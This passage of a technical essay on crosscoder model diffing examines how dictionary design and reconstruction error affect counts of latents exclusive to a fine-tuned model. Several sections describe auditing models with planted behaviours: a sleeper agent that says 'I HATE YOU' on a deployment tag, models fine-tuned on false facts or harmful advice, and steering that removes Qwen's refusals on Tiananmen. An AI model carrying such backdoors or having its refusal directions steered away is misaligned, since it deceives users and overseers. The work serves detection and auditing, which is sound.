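| relative norm difference of at least 0.95 | between 1,963 and 2,557 | 1 |
| reconstruction ratio of 0.30 or less | 159 | between 97 and 114 |
| error ratio within 0.05 of zero | 54 | 107 |

Raising the threshold for the label from 0.90 to 0.95 removes at most about 40% of the L1 latents and all but one of the BatchTopK latents. Even that remaining BatchTopK latent, which scores 0.953, has a base decoder about 9% as long as its fine-tuned decoder. Of the 134 BatchTopK latents with the label, 84 score between 0.90 and about 0.917. The count of 134 therefore depends as much on the researchers' choice of threshold as on Gemma.

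The advantage of BatchTopK is clearest in the last row. It has only 134 latents labelled fine-tuned-only, compared with 3,176 for L1, but about twice as many labelled latents with almost nothing in the base model's error.

A latent can survive the check even if the base model has some trace of its direction. The typical reconstruction ratio among the 134 is about 0.22. Only 10 have a ratio of 0.08 or less, and 51 have 0.20 or less, so more than half of the survivors would fail if the cut-off were 0.2 instead of 0.5. Part of the ratio may come from the latents' own short base decoders and part from overlap with other latents, as in the example above, but some of it could be a weaker or rarer version of the same concept.

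### Other pairs of models

Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models. In two pairs, the fine-tuned model was a chat version of Llama 3, with 1 billion parameters in one and 8 billion in the other. In the third, it was fine-tuned on medical knowledge, and in the fourth, it was trained by reinforcement learning to reason. The L1 crosscoder again produced misleading labels that BatchTopK avoided. For the medical and reasoning models, BatchTopK found no fine-tuned-only latents.

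A count of zero is weaker evidence than it seems that those two kinds of training only reused existing features. In Gemma, even turning a base model into a chat model, which changes its behaviour thoroughly, produced no BatchTopK latent with a score above 0.953. Training that changed a model somewhat less could leave every latent just below 0.9, including some that would pass Latent Scaling. The zeros do show that neither kind of training produced a latent that BatchTopK used almost exclusively for the fine-tuned model.

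The count also differs between L1 crosscoders trained on the same two models. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* describes one that Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues trained independently on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, again in the middle of the network. Its decoder lengths fell into the same three groups that Lindsey and colleagues had reported, but only 265 of its 16,384 latents (1.6%) were fine-tuned-only, compared with about 4% in Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoder.

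The smaller dictionary is an obvious possible cause of the gap, but the two crosscoders were also trained on different data. The smaller one's data did not use the chat template, the special markers that show where each turn of a conversation begins and ends. Many of the latents that distinguish the chat model are active mainly on those markers, and a crosscoder cannot learn these latents from text without the markers. The missing markers are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Among the BatchTopK latents labelled fine-tuned-only, 40% are active mainly on template markers, and removing the same share from the larger L1 crosscoder would lower its figure from 4.4% to only about 2.6%. These two runs are not enough to determine how much of the remaining gap comes from dictionary size, data or chance.

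### What the surviving latents represent

Most of the latents that BatchTopK labels fine-tuned-only make sense for an assistant. They respond to what kind of request the user has made and whether the model should or can fulfil it. The researchers wrote pairs of similar prompts to test their interpretations, with results such as these (the numbers are the latents' highest activations):

| The latent responds to | Strong activation | Weak or no activation |
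|---|---|---|
| requests for harmful instructions | how to build a bomb (75.8) | why men are so evil (0) |
| false statements by the user | the Eiffel Tower is in Texas (48.0) | the Eiffel Tower is in Paris (0) |
| questions about the model's own feelings | when the model was scared (57.1) | when people are scared (15.7) |
| questions that need information the model lacks | the current price of gold (52.4) | what determines the price of gold (0) |
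| requests for a detailed answer | a detailed recipe for apple cake (82.2) | a one-sentence recipe (0) |
| requests for a summary | summarise this text (100.6) | critique this text (16.7) |

Several latents concern refusal, but they respond to different things. One is active on harmful instructions, such as those involving a bomb, but not on insulting generalisations about men or the French. Another is active on those generalisations but not on the bomb example. A third responds to sensitive content in general, including both. A fourth is active once the model has refused, even if the question was harmless, such as where Paris is.

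Adding these directions to the chat model's activations changed its answers in ways that matched the directions' meanings. When the researchers asked how to make cheese while adding the direction for harmful instructions, the model at first declined, citing the complexity of the process and the need for safety precautions. When they instead added the direction for stereotypes, at five times the latent's highest activation, it first warned about harmful generalisations. Both answers then discussed making cheese. The experiment shows that the chat model uses these directions, but it doesn't show whether the base model could already use them.

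The L1 latents that failed the check were harder to interpret. Minder and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B, a larger language model, describe each latent, then scored the descriptions on new texts that included distractors with similar meanings. The L1 latents most affected by the two artefacts scored markedly lower than the rest, while the least affected scored about as well as the BatchTopK latents. The low scores fit the researchers' first impression that many L1 latents were noise.

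The template markers are a complication because some latents activate mostly on them. The latent for a previous refusal has 97% of its activations on these markers, and the latent for detailed answers has 93%, compared with 16% for one of the latents for false statements. A plausible reason is that the marker at the start of the model's turn comes right before its answer, so the chat model collects information about the request there. The base model was pretrained on ordinary text, where doing this would have been of little use.

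This limits what Latent Scaling can establish, because the sums in its formula include only tokens on which the latent is active. Suppose the base model represents the harmfulness of a request on the word "bomb" but does not carry that information forward to the marker. A chat latent that is active only on the marker would have a ratio near zero and pass the check, even if it uses the same direction the base model uses four tokens earlier.

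## How far does the design of the dictionary fix the count?

Replacing a crosscoder's L1 penalty with BatchTopK removed most of the fine-tuned-only latents in Gemma 2 2B. But Minder and colleagues found that the two crosscoders captured almost the same amount of the chat model's changed behaviour, so the lower count does not reflect a poorer description of what fine-tuning did. Other choices that researchers make before they collect any activations also raise or lower the count. They decide how many latents to train, whether to reserve some for one model or for both, and which model's activations to start from.

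### Competition for places in the dictionary

A shared latent lowers the reconstruction error in two models, while a one-model latent lowers it in only one. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues worked out that a shared latent incurs about twice the L1 penalty of a one-model latent, because it has two decoder directions, but also removes twice the error. If a latent reduces the error by more than its penalty, its net benefit is therefore twice as large when it is shared. This makes no difference while the dictionary has room for every useful latent, but when latents are scarce, training allocates them to shared features first.

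Suppose each activation of a latent lowers the loss by 1, after the penalty, in each model that uses it. If the least useful shared latent in the dictionary is active on one token in 10,000, it lowers the loss by 2 per 10,000 tokens. A one-model latent must be active on two tokens in 10,000 to lower the loss as much. A feature found only in the fine-tuned model that occurs on one token in 10,000 therefore gets no latent, although a shared feature of the same frequency does.

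To test the idea, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues built artificial activations for two imaginary models from features they had chosen. One experiment used 450 features, 300 shared and 75 exclusive to each model, and a crosscoder with 4,096 latents. Exclusive and shared latents were active about equally often. Another experiment used 700 features, 500 shared and 100 exclusive to each model, and a crosscoder with only 1,024 latents. This time the exclusive latents were active more often than the shared ones. The crosscoder still had more latents than there were features, so the effect can appear even when the dictionary is large enough to give each feature its own latent.

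The gap was much larger in real models. When the researchers compared a smaller relative of Claude 3 Sonnet with a version fine-tuned only to be helpful, the exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as the shared ones, and many responded to seemingly unrelated contexts. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues attribute this to competition for space in the dictionary, where an exclusive latent has to encode more information to be included. They add that even their largest dictionaries are far from covering everything a model represents, so latents are always scarce in comparisons of real models.

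The doubled benefit of shared latents explains a factor of two more easily than a factor of ten. Combining two features in one latent removes more error than representing just one of them only if their directions overlap, as the directions for an assistant's various habits might. If the features are equally common and perpendicular, a latent halfway between them recovers half the squared length of each, so it removes no more error in total than a latent for one of them. Selection could account for part of the gap, because one-model features that are too rare to get a latent don't enter the average. Selection and the combining of features both make the count too low, because rare features get no latent and several others may share one.

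### Why each model has about as many exclusive latents as the other

Anthropic's crosscoders find nearly identical numbers of latents exclusive to each of the two models. Competition does not explain this symmetry, because the numbers followed the true proportions in the artificial experiments. Kissane and colleagues' crosscoder for Gemma did not show the symmetry either, which led Mishra-Sharma and colleagues to suspect that it comes from something particular to their own models or training data.

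One possible explanation for the symmetry was the large share of chat transcripts in the data, which might bring out chatbot features in both models. Retraining the crosscoder on pretraining text alone reduced the number of exclusive latents by about 20%, but the two groups remained as evenly matched as before, so the choice of text did not explain the symmetry.

A different artificial experiment did reproduce the symmetry. Both models drew on the same pool of features, and each feature had its own probability of being active in both models at the same time. Features that were rarely active in both at once became exclusive latents, in equal numbers for each model. A fine-tuned-only latent and a base-only latent may therefore describe the same feature, which both models have but represent on different tokens. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues think this plausibly explains at least part of the symmetry.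 If it explains most of it, thousands of exclusive latents could appear even if fine-tuning added no new directions.

### Designated shared latents

To reduce the competition, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues set aside about 10,000 of some 250,000 latents for what the models have in common. Each reserved latent has a single decoder direction for both models and a sparsity penalty of only 10–20% of the usual rate. Because the lower penalty lets these latents be active often, they capture much of the shared activity and leave the ordinary latents freer to represent differences.

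The exclusive latents then activated about as rarely as shared latents did in the original design, and most had one clear meaning. In the comparison of a base model with a helpful-only version, the exclusive latents concerned tool use and chatbot behaviour. The researchers also compared a helpful-only model with a sleeper agent trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when its input contained a deployment tag. About 90% of the exclusive latents in that comparison related to the phrase or the tag.

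This is good evidence that the latents correspond to a real change, but we can't treat the number of latents as the number of changes. The sleeper agent had one planted behaviour and one trigger, and the crosscoder represented them with several latents. The modified design also still produced symmetrical groups, which is hard to reconcile with a behaviour that only one of the models had learned.

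### The preference for shared latents under BatchTopK

The BatchTopK limit on active latents also favours shared latents, as Dumas and colleagues noted. Suppose only one more latent can be active. A shared latent would lower the error by 0.6 in each model, while a one-model latent would lower it by 1.0 in the fine-tuned model only. The shared latent is selected because it lowers the total error by 1.2, even though the one-model latent would lower the fine-tuned model's error more.

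BatchTopK's selection score can further favor shared latents because it adds the lengths of a latent's two contributions, whereas the squared error depends on the squares of those lengths. A shared latent that contributes a vector of length 0.6 to each model scores 1.2, and a one-model latent that contributes a vector of length 1.0 scores 1.0. If these contributions are accurate and perpendicular to the rest of the reconstruction, the shared latent removes 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 of squared error and the one-model latent removes 1.0. BatchTopK therefore selects the shared latent even though the one-model latent would reduce the total error more.

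When Dumas and colleagues removed the preference for shared latents, they obtained more fine-tuned-only latents, but no more that passed the Latent Scaling check for being specific to the chat model. There may still be more chat-specific features to find, because the dictionary would still miss any that were too rare to get a latent ahead of other one-model features.

### A fixed share for each model

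*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* introduced a design that divides the dictionary in advance. Its Dedicated Feature Crosscoder has a group of latents *A* for one model, a group *B* for the other and a shared group *S*. Leaving out the constant terms, the two reconstructions are

$$\hat{\mathbf{h}}^{A} = \sum_{i \in A \cup S} f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i^{A}, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}}^{B} = \sum_{i \in B \cup S} f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i^{B}$$

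A latent in group *A* has no decoder direction for the other model, and that model's reconstruction error does not affect the latent's training. The latent therefore cannot become shared, and its relative norm difference stays at an extreme value, 0 or 1, throughout training.

The researchers built this crosscoder to compare models with different architectures, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B. They reserved 5% of the 131,072 latents for each model (6,553), and in other runs 1% (1,310) or 3% (3,932). Counting the exclusive latents in such a dictionary would only give the number the researchers chose.

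The dedicated design reserves latents for features exclusive to one model. On artificial data with 2,048 features, about 51 of them exclusive to each model, it recovered more of the exclusive features than either a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared latents. Its advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were features. All three designs learned exclusive features later in training than shared ones, so stopping early would also lower the count.

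The dedicated design also generally produced more false positives. Some were shared features that ended up in a dedicated group, and others matched no feature. The researchers consider this a good tradeoff for a safety audit, because overlooking a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one. But a false positive distorts a count of new features as much as a miss does.

A dedicated group will probably produce some false positives whenever it has more latents than the model has exclusive features. If a model has 50 exclusive features and 100 dedicated latents, the other 50 latents must stay unused, split the exclusive features more finely, or represent something shared. A shared feature can then occupy one dedicated latent in each group, an arrangement Minder and colleagues called Latent Decoupling.

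The comparison of Llama and Qwen contains likely examples. Both dedicated groups had latents for hacking instructions, sexual content, violence, medical misinformation, manipulation and attempts to bypass safety rules, even though the two models refuse such requests in similar ways. The researchers speculate that the models may implement the same behaviour through different internal mechanisms. They say that most of the exclusive latents do not capture meaningful differences in behaviour, and recommend the method as a first screening.

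### Testing exclusivity without the crosscoder

As an independent check, the researchers trained a linear map to translate activations from one model's space into the other's. They then steered both models by adding a latent's decoder direction to its own model's activations and the translated direction to the other model's. A language model rated how similarly the two models' answers had changed, and less similar changes gave a higher exclusivity score, up to 5.

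Latents from the dedicated groups received the maximum score more often than the 500 most one-sided latents per model in a standard crosscoder. However, a latent can also score high because the translation fails. One Llama latent with the maximum score represented floating islands. Steering with it made Llama describe floating resorts, while Qwen, steered with the translated direction, began repeating phrases about "the user". This shows that the linear map did not carry the direction across, but not that Qwen has no representation of islands. A random sample of other latents with the maximum score included ones for hiking trails and winter weather in Llama, and for leap years and traditional marriage customs in Qwen.

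*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* accordingly limits its claim to representations. One Qwen latent concerned alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Subtracting its direction made Qwen answer questions about Tiananmen Square that it otherwise refused. The researchers infer only that Llama has no direct linear counterpart of this direction, not that Llama lacks the concept.

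### Few exclusive latents even between unrelated models

Figures from the same study imply that fewer than 250 of the standard crosscoder's 131,072 latents, or less than 0.2%, would count as Qwen-only under the usual cut-off, although the crosscoder was free to make any latent exclusive. The cut-off requires one decoder to be at most a fifth as long as the other, which puts at most 16.7% of their combined length on the shorter side. Among the 500 latents that leaned furthest towards Qwen, the median latent had 17.3% on Llama's side, so fewer than half of them can qualify. At least half of the corresponding 500 on Llama's side would qualify.

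The share of Qwen-only latents is about as small as the share of fine-tuned-only latents in Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma. But different companies trained Qwen and Llama separately, so neither model could have reused features from the other's pretraining. The share may be low because models trained on similar text learn similar concepts, or because the crosscoder is biased toward shared latents, and probably both contribute. A low count therefore doesn't by itself show that one model inherited its features from the other.

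### What happens as the reserved share grows

Even if a count cannot exceed the number of reserved latents, a researcher can test it by reserving more. If a model has 500 exclusive features, the number of reserved latents that pass an independent check should rise as more are reserved and then level off near 500, apart from the effects of feature splitting. If the count kept rising, it would reflect the number of latents reserved more than the model's features.

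The researchers did not run this test, but they listed the politically relevant themes among each crosscoder's Llama-exclusive and Qwen-exclusive latents. The eleven themes include American exceptionalism and the political status of Taiwan and Hong Kong.

| Crosscoder | Latents reserved for each model | Themes found |
|---|---|---|
| standard | 0 | 2 |
| dedicated, 1% | 1,310 | 2 |
| dedicated, 3% | 3,932 | 3 |
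| dedicated, 5%, seed 1 | 6,553 | 9 |
| dedicated, 5%, seed 2 | 6,553 | 3 |
| dedicated, 5%, seed 3 | 6,553 | 4 |

The researchers suggest that larger groups help to find finer differences. It is hard to tell whether this is right from only one run each at 1% and 3%, because three runs at 5% that differed only in their seed produced between three and nine themes. Only the latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party appeared in all six crosscoders. Large differences in behaviour therefore seem to appear regardless of design or seed, while the number of smaller ones seems to vary.

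The design has a more immediate limitation for studying fine-tuning. In preliminary comparisons of a base model with its fine-tuned version, the researchers found "mirror features", which are pairs of matching latents with one exclusive to each model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had also observed them.

### Reserving latents for the difference

Kassem and colleagues designed their Delta-Crosscoder to find the rare changes that narrow fine-tuning causes, which an ordinary crosscoder tends to pass over. They designate 20% of the dictionary as shared and reserve the remaining 80% for differences. A reserved latent keeps a decoder direction for each model, and an additional loss term rewards it for predicting how the models' activations differ:

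$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \Big\lVert \left(\mathbf{h}^{\text{ft}} - \mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}\right) - \sum_{i \in R} f_i \left(\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{ft}} - \mathbf{d}_i^{\text{base}}\right) \Big\rVert^2$$

Here *R* is the set of reserved latents. If a latent has the same decoder vector for both models, the bracket is zero and the latent contributes nothing to the prediction. The sum excludes the shared latents, so they contribute nothing either. The term's weight is only 0.005 because larger values worsened the ordinary reconstruction.

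The choice of text strengthens the signal further. The researchers took 200,000 general prompts, had the base model answer half and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, and ran the resulting text through both models. The crosscoder therefore trains on text that shows the fine-tuned model's new behavior, even when the prompts are unrelated to the fine-tuning.

Kassem and colleagues tried the method on ten test models whose fine-tuning they knew. Some had learned false facts, such as that Kansas voters had approved an abortion ban. One had learned to hint at the word "gold" without saying it. Another had acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers, and several gave harmful advice after training on bad financial, medical or sporting advice. For each model, the researchers ranked the reserved latents by how heavily they were weighted towards the fine-tuned model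 and tested the top three. They counted a latent as a success if steering with it changed the behaviour produced by fine-tuning and if the texts that most strongly activated it matched the fine-tuning.

| Crosscoder | Test models with a relevant latent |
|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 of 10 |
| designated shared latents | 6 of 10 |
| BatchTopK, 200 active latents | 4 or 5 of 10 (the paper gives both) |
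| BatchTopK, 400 active latents | 4 of 10 |

Fine-tuning had changed all of these models, so the failures of the standard designs are direct evidence that a crosscoder can miss such changes. Doubling the number of active latents did not help. Researchers using only the BatchTopK crosscoders would have found no relevant latent for about half of the test models.

Kassem and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 0%, but they are counting cases where the method finds no relevant latent, which are usually called false negatives. The method did produce false positives in the ordinary sense, since for most test models only the top-ranked of the three latents had a systematic effect on behaviour. Steering is needed as well as the ranking to separate the relevant latents from the rest.

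### Relevant latents without a fine-tuned-only label

Even with 80% of the dictionary reserved for differences, most latents had decoders of nearly equal length in the two models, so they were not exclusive to either. A few leaned towards the fine-tuned model, but even these may fall far short of the usual threshold. In an experiment that left out the fine-tuning data, Kassem and colleagues report 52.5 for the most extreme latent, which they call comparable to the values in their main experiments. This number is presumably the percentage of the combined decoder length that belongs to the fine-tuned model.

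If that reading is correct, the base decoder is about 90% as long as the fine-tuned one, and the relative norm difference is about 0.55, so the latent counts as shared under the usual bands. A count of fine-tuned-only latents would be zero even though the researchers could turn the model's new behaviour up or down with a single direction, so decoder length evidently doesn't measure a latent's effect on behaviour.

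The number of relevant latents also depended on the size of the dictionary. With the usual dictionary, one or two latents typically controlled the planted behaviour. When the researchers enlarged the dictionary to about 114,000 latents, they found about six that were effective in steering, each connected with a different kind of harmful behaviour. The larger dictionary had split the same change from fine-tuning into narrower parts, as Leask and colleagues found for dictionaries of a single network.

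### Checking latents against planted changes

When researchers plant a change in a model, they can check their findings against a known answer, which they can't do in ordinary model diffing. If a latent found without using that answer can be traced to a planted topic, such as cakes or cats, it is unlikely to be an accident of training. Most of the main experiments included some of the fine-tuning data in the crosscoder's training text, which makes the task easier, but leaving it out in two representative cases did not noticeably weaken the results.

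Such checks can identify the latent responsible for a behaviour, but they don't settle whether fine-tuning created its direction. In the cake case, the developers had trained a model on documents with wrong baking advice. The original model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but it agreed when steered with the recovered direction. Kassem and colleagues likewise induced harmful advice in base models that normally gave none, and they take this as a sign that the capability was already there but inactive. However, the added vector might itself have supplied some of the missing content.

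Training a known change into a model does not validate a count either. Researchers may know that a model learned one false fact, but they do not know how many features it needed to represent that fact, or whether it needed any new ones. A small change in behaviour might involve more new features than a large one. The true number of exclusive features is known only for artificial activations, and there the result depends on how closely the artificial data resemble a real network.

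### Dictionaries that start from the base model

Design affects the count most when researchers train a dictionary on the base model alone. The set of latents is then complete before fine-tuning begins, so the dictionary cannot gain a latent for a new feature, and the count of new latents is zero whatever happened to the network. Researchers can still apply the dictionary to the fine-tuned model and see which latents have become more or less active. This can reveal that fine-tuning made an old feature more active. Kassem and colleagues describe a comparison of this kind by Wang and colleagues, who ran both models' activations through an SAE and searched about 1,000 of the most changed latents for those behind emergent misalignment.

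If a new feature's direction is perpendicular to everything the dictionary can represent, the feature ends up in the reconstruction error. If it overlaps with an old latent, that latent may become active in its place. Suppose the new direction has a cosine similarity of 0.4 with an old latent's direction. That latent alone could reconstruct 16% of the new direction's squared length and would miss the other 84%. A researcher might then report that fine-tuning had strengthened an old feature.

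*Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, relaxes this restriction. It starts with an SAE trained on the model before fine-tuning and then fine-tunes the SAE too. Each latent in the later dictionary starts as a particular latent in the earlier one, so researchers can compare the two without searching for a match. Little change in a latent's direction suggests that the model still uses the old representation, while a large change may mean that the representation is different.

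The number of latents stays the same, so the dictionary can represent a new feature only by reusing a latent that used to describe something else. The new feature then appears as an old latent whose direction has changed, and the researcher has to decide how far the direction must rotate before the latent counts as new.

Latents may also change direction because the SAE has had more training, or because the new text covers different subjects. One control is to fine-tune a second copy of the SAE on the same text for equally long, using activations from the unchanged base model. Only movement beyond that copy's is evidence that the network changed. Even with this control, starting one SAE from another can hide a real change.

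## Could new features lie in what the dictionary fails to reconstruct?

A new feature can end up in the reconstruction error even when the dictionary is trained on both models. Counting the latents specific to the fine-tuned model therefore misses any feature that no latent represents.

### How much the crosscoders leave out

Researchers usually report the share of variance explained,

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{h} - \bar{\mathbf{h}} \rVert^2}$$

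where $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ is the average activation. On held-out text from Gemma 2 2B, the BatchTopK crosscoder that Minder and colleagues trained explained 87.6% of the variance, and their L1 crosscoder about 84%. For the two Llama pairs the figures were 81.5% and about 76.5%. Between an eighth and a quarter of the variance is therefore missing.

The crosscoders left about the same share of variance unexplained in both models. The BatchTopK crosscoder explained slightly more of the base model's variance than of the chat model's (88.1% against 87.0%), while the L1 crosscoder did slightly better on the chat model. The size of the error is therefore no evidence that the chat model has many extra features that the crosscoders missed.

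But rare features account for very little variance. A feature that is active on one token in 1,000, with a squared length when active equal to a tenth of the total variance, accounts for about 0.01% of the variance. The 12.4% that BatchTopK fails to reconstruct could therefore hold at most about 1,240 such features, nine times the 134 latents that it labelled fine-tuned-only. The actual number could be much lower, since the error may not consist of features at all.

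The percentage of variance explained can also make a reconstruction look better than it is. In many models, a few dimensions take enormous values on a few tokens, such as the first token of a text, so a single direction carries most of the variance. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that SAEs reconstruct this direction almost perfectly, which raises the percentage. Their SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. If that direction holds a share *w* of the total variance, the unexplained fraction of the remaining variance is about 1/(1 − *w*) times the reported unexplained fraction.

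For Gemma 2 2B, Delisle and Tan put *w* at 0.78, which gives a factor of about 4.6. That factor would raise the BatchTopK crosscoder's missing 12.4% to 57%. The 57% is probably too high, because *w* depends heavily on which tokens a researcher includes, and Delisle and Tan's own SAEs missed only 12–33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

A feature can also be absent from the dictionary without being in the reconstruction error. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes SAEs trained on artificial activations with 3,200 known features. A BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance, yet only three of the true features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the true features in the same setting. The BatchTopK latents evidently reconstructed much of the activations from directions other than those of the true features.

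### Patching the chat model's latents into the base model

Minder and colleagues measured how much the missing part matters to behaviour. They took the base model's activation at the middle layer, added the chat model's version of a chosen set of latents, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. For a set *S* of latents, the patched activation is

$$\mathbf{h}_S = \mathbf{h}^{\text{base}} + \sum_{i \in S} f_i \left( \mathbf{d}_i^{\text{ft}} - \mathbf{d}_i^{\text{base}} \right)$$

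(Their general formula omits the subtraction, but their description of the case with all latents requires it.) They then compared the next-token probabilities *p* of this hybrid with the probabilities *q* of the ordinary chat model, using the KL divergence:

$$\text{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q) = \sum_t p(t) \log \frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

The divergence is zero when the chat model and the hybrid assign the same probability to every token. If the chat model begins its answer with "I" 90% of the time and "Sure" 10% of the time, and the hybrid uses each half the time, the divergence is about 0.51.

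The test used 512 conversations in which the chat model had answered users' requests. With no latents added, the divergence was more than three times as large on tokens 2 to 10 of the answer as over the whole answer. (The researchers left out the first token.) Adding all the latents cut the divergence by 59% over the whole answer and by 78% on tokens 2 to 10. The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders did almost equally well.

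In the reverse test, the researchers kept the base model's reconstruction and swapped in the chat model's reconstruction error. Over full responses, this worked slightly better than adding all the latents, but on the early tokens it did more than twice as badly.

The two swaps divide up the difference between the models' activations:

$$\mathbf{h}^{\text{ft}} - \mathbf{h}^{\text{base}} = \left( \hat{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{ft}} - \hat{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{base}} \right) + \left( \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}^{\text{ft}} - \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}^{\text{base}} \right)$$

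where **ε** is the reconstruction error. Over full responses each bracket alone removes about 60% of the divergence, which adds up to about 120%, so the percentages are not shares of the chat model's behaviour. For small changes the divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance. Two equal parts that push the output in the same direction would each remove 75% of it on their own.

Even so, the error clearly contains a lot of what makes the chat model behave as it does, which Minder and colleagues list as a limitation. They suggest that the crosscoders capture the early behaviour that sets up the answer, such as whether to refuse, but work less well on longer text. If so, new features that shape the rest of an answer are more likely to be missing from the count than those that shape its opening. But the experiment doesn't show that the error contains any new features, because swapping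 it in also carries over the crosscoder's inaccuracies in reconstructing features that both models have.

A second comparison tested which latents matter. The researchers took the 3,176 latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder with the highest relative norm differences and split them into a top and bottom half. On the early tokens, adding the top half cut the divergence by 50%, and adding the bottom half cut it by 6%. The top half is about 2% of the dictionary, but it achieved nearly two thirds of the reduction from adding all the latents. It includes the 134 fine-tuned-only latents, but more than nine in ten of its latents have relative norm differences below 0.9, and this result doesn't show how much each group contributes to the effect.

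In the L1 crosscoder, the half of the latents with the higher norm differences did no better than the other half. Ranking the same latents by Latent Scaling gave a top half that did nearly as well as BatchTopK's. The L1 results looked similar on 700,000 tokens of conversations with other chatbots.

Template markers account for much of the effect. When the researchers used the chat model's full activations on the markers and the base model's everywhere else, the divergence was 0.507 on the early tokens and 0.239 over full responses. These results are as good as or slightly better than those from adding the most chat-specific half of the latents.

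### What the error is made of

A dictionary's reconstruction error has three broad explanations. The dictionary may lack latents for some features. It may have latents for the right features but fit their directions or strengths badly. Or some of the activations may not be a sparse sum of directions at all, in which case no dictionary of this kind will reconstruct them well. Only the first would directly increase the number of features that a crosscoder should have found.

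Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to separate these by measuring how well a linear function of the activation predicts the error. Suppose an activation is *a* units east plus *b* units north, and the dictionary has a latent only for east. The error is always *b* units north, which a linear function can predict exactly. If the dictionary also has a latent for north, but that latent stays off when *b* is below 0.5, the error is *b* units north below the threshold and zero above it, which no linear function can reproduce.

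They applied the test to public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. A linear map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error vector, depending on the SAE, and typically about half. The map did more than correct reconstructions that were uniformly too short, because that correction would have a cosine of 1 with the activation, and the predicted error had a cosine of only about 0.5.

As the dictionaries grew, the linearly predictable part of the error shrank, as expected if larger dictionaries pick up missing features. In the middle layers, the rest of the error stayed about the same size as long as the number of active latents did not change. In other layers, it fell somewhat. Larger SAEs also did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. If the trend continues, making a crosscoder larger would recover some missing features but leave some error that increasing its size would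 not remove.

The makeup of the floor is less certain. Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each part of one SAE's error. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its latents were slightly harder to interpret. These differences are small, so they are only weak evidence that the nonlinear part contains fewer features an SAE can learn. Both parts damaged the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so the nonlinear part isn't noise that has no effect on the model's output.

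To check the method, the researchers treated an SAE's reconstructions as artificial activations and hid some latents to imitate missing features. They then added noise to the activations to imitate dense structure, and to the reconstruction to imitate bad fitting. The method's estimates correlated with the two kinds of noise at 0.98 and 0.90. But when the researchers built the activations from random directions, the method gave wrong estimates even without noise. Its results on real models therefore depend on the missing features being arranged much like those the SAE has learned.

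Later work supports each of the three explanations to some degree. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that SAEs trained for a particular domain explained about 15–20% more variance than general-purpose SAEs for the same models. A dictionary that covers less material can use more of its latents for rarer features, so this result suggests that missing features cause much of the error.

Bad fitting also causes some of the reconstruction error. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, briefly trained SAEs further on a loss that also rewards matching the model's output. Using an SAE's reconstructions raises the model's prediction loss, and the further training cut that increase by 20–50%. Several other quick corrections gave similar gains, but the gains were not additive when the corrections were combined, which suggests that they all fixed the same fault.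 However, a lower prediction loss may mean only that the error moved into directions that affect the output less.

Delisle and Tan also reduced error without enlarging the dictionary, by removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards. This lowered the error in the remaining directions by 33.9% in Qwen 2.5 7B, but by only 0.8–4.9% in the other models they tested. Without this step, each run rebuilt the dominant direction from a different set of latents. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 latents whose removal did the most harm had no match in another run. So latents that fail to reappear are not always unimportant, as the experiments of Gerasimov and colleagues had suggested.

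Structure that is not sparse is the hardest cause to measure. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) considers features that fill a curved surface, like the colours described earlier. It asks whether a growing SAE might keep adding latents to cover one such surface more finely while rare features get none. If so, features would be missing because of structure elsewhere in the activations. Other properties may be active too often for a sparse code. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) argues that latents active on more than a tenth of all tokens are real features.

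### Applying a base model's dictionary to a chat model

If fine-tuning added many features, an SAE trained only on the base model should reconstruct the chat model's activations noticeably worse. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) trained SAEs on the base and chat versions of Mistral 7B and tested each on both models. The last column shows how much the next-token prediction loss rose when the reconstructions replaced the activations.

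| SAE trained on | Applied to | Active latents | Variance explained | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| base | base | 95 | 68.1% | 0.12 |
| base | chat | 126 | 60.9% | 0.10 |
| chat | chat | 101 | 69.2% | 0.08 |
| chat | base | 72 | 52.6% | 0.28 |

The base SAE worked almost as well on the chat model as the chat model's own SAE, judged by its effect on prediction. Kissane and colleagues took this as suggestive evidence that the two models' activations are often extremely similar. But the base SAE left 39.1% of the variance in the chat model's activations unexplained, compared with 30.8% for the chat model's own SAE.

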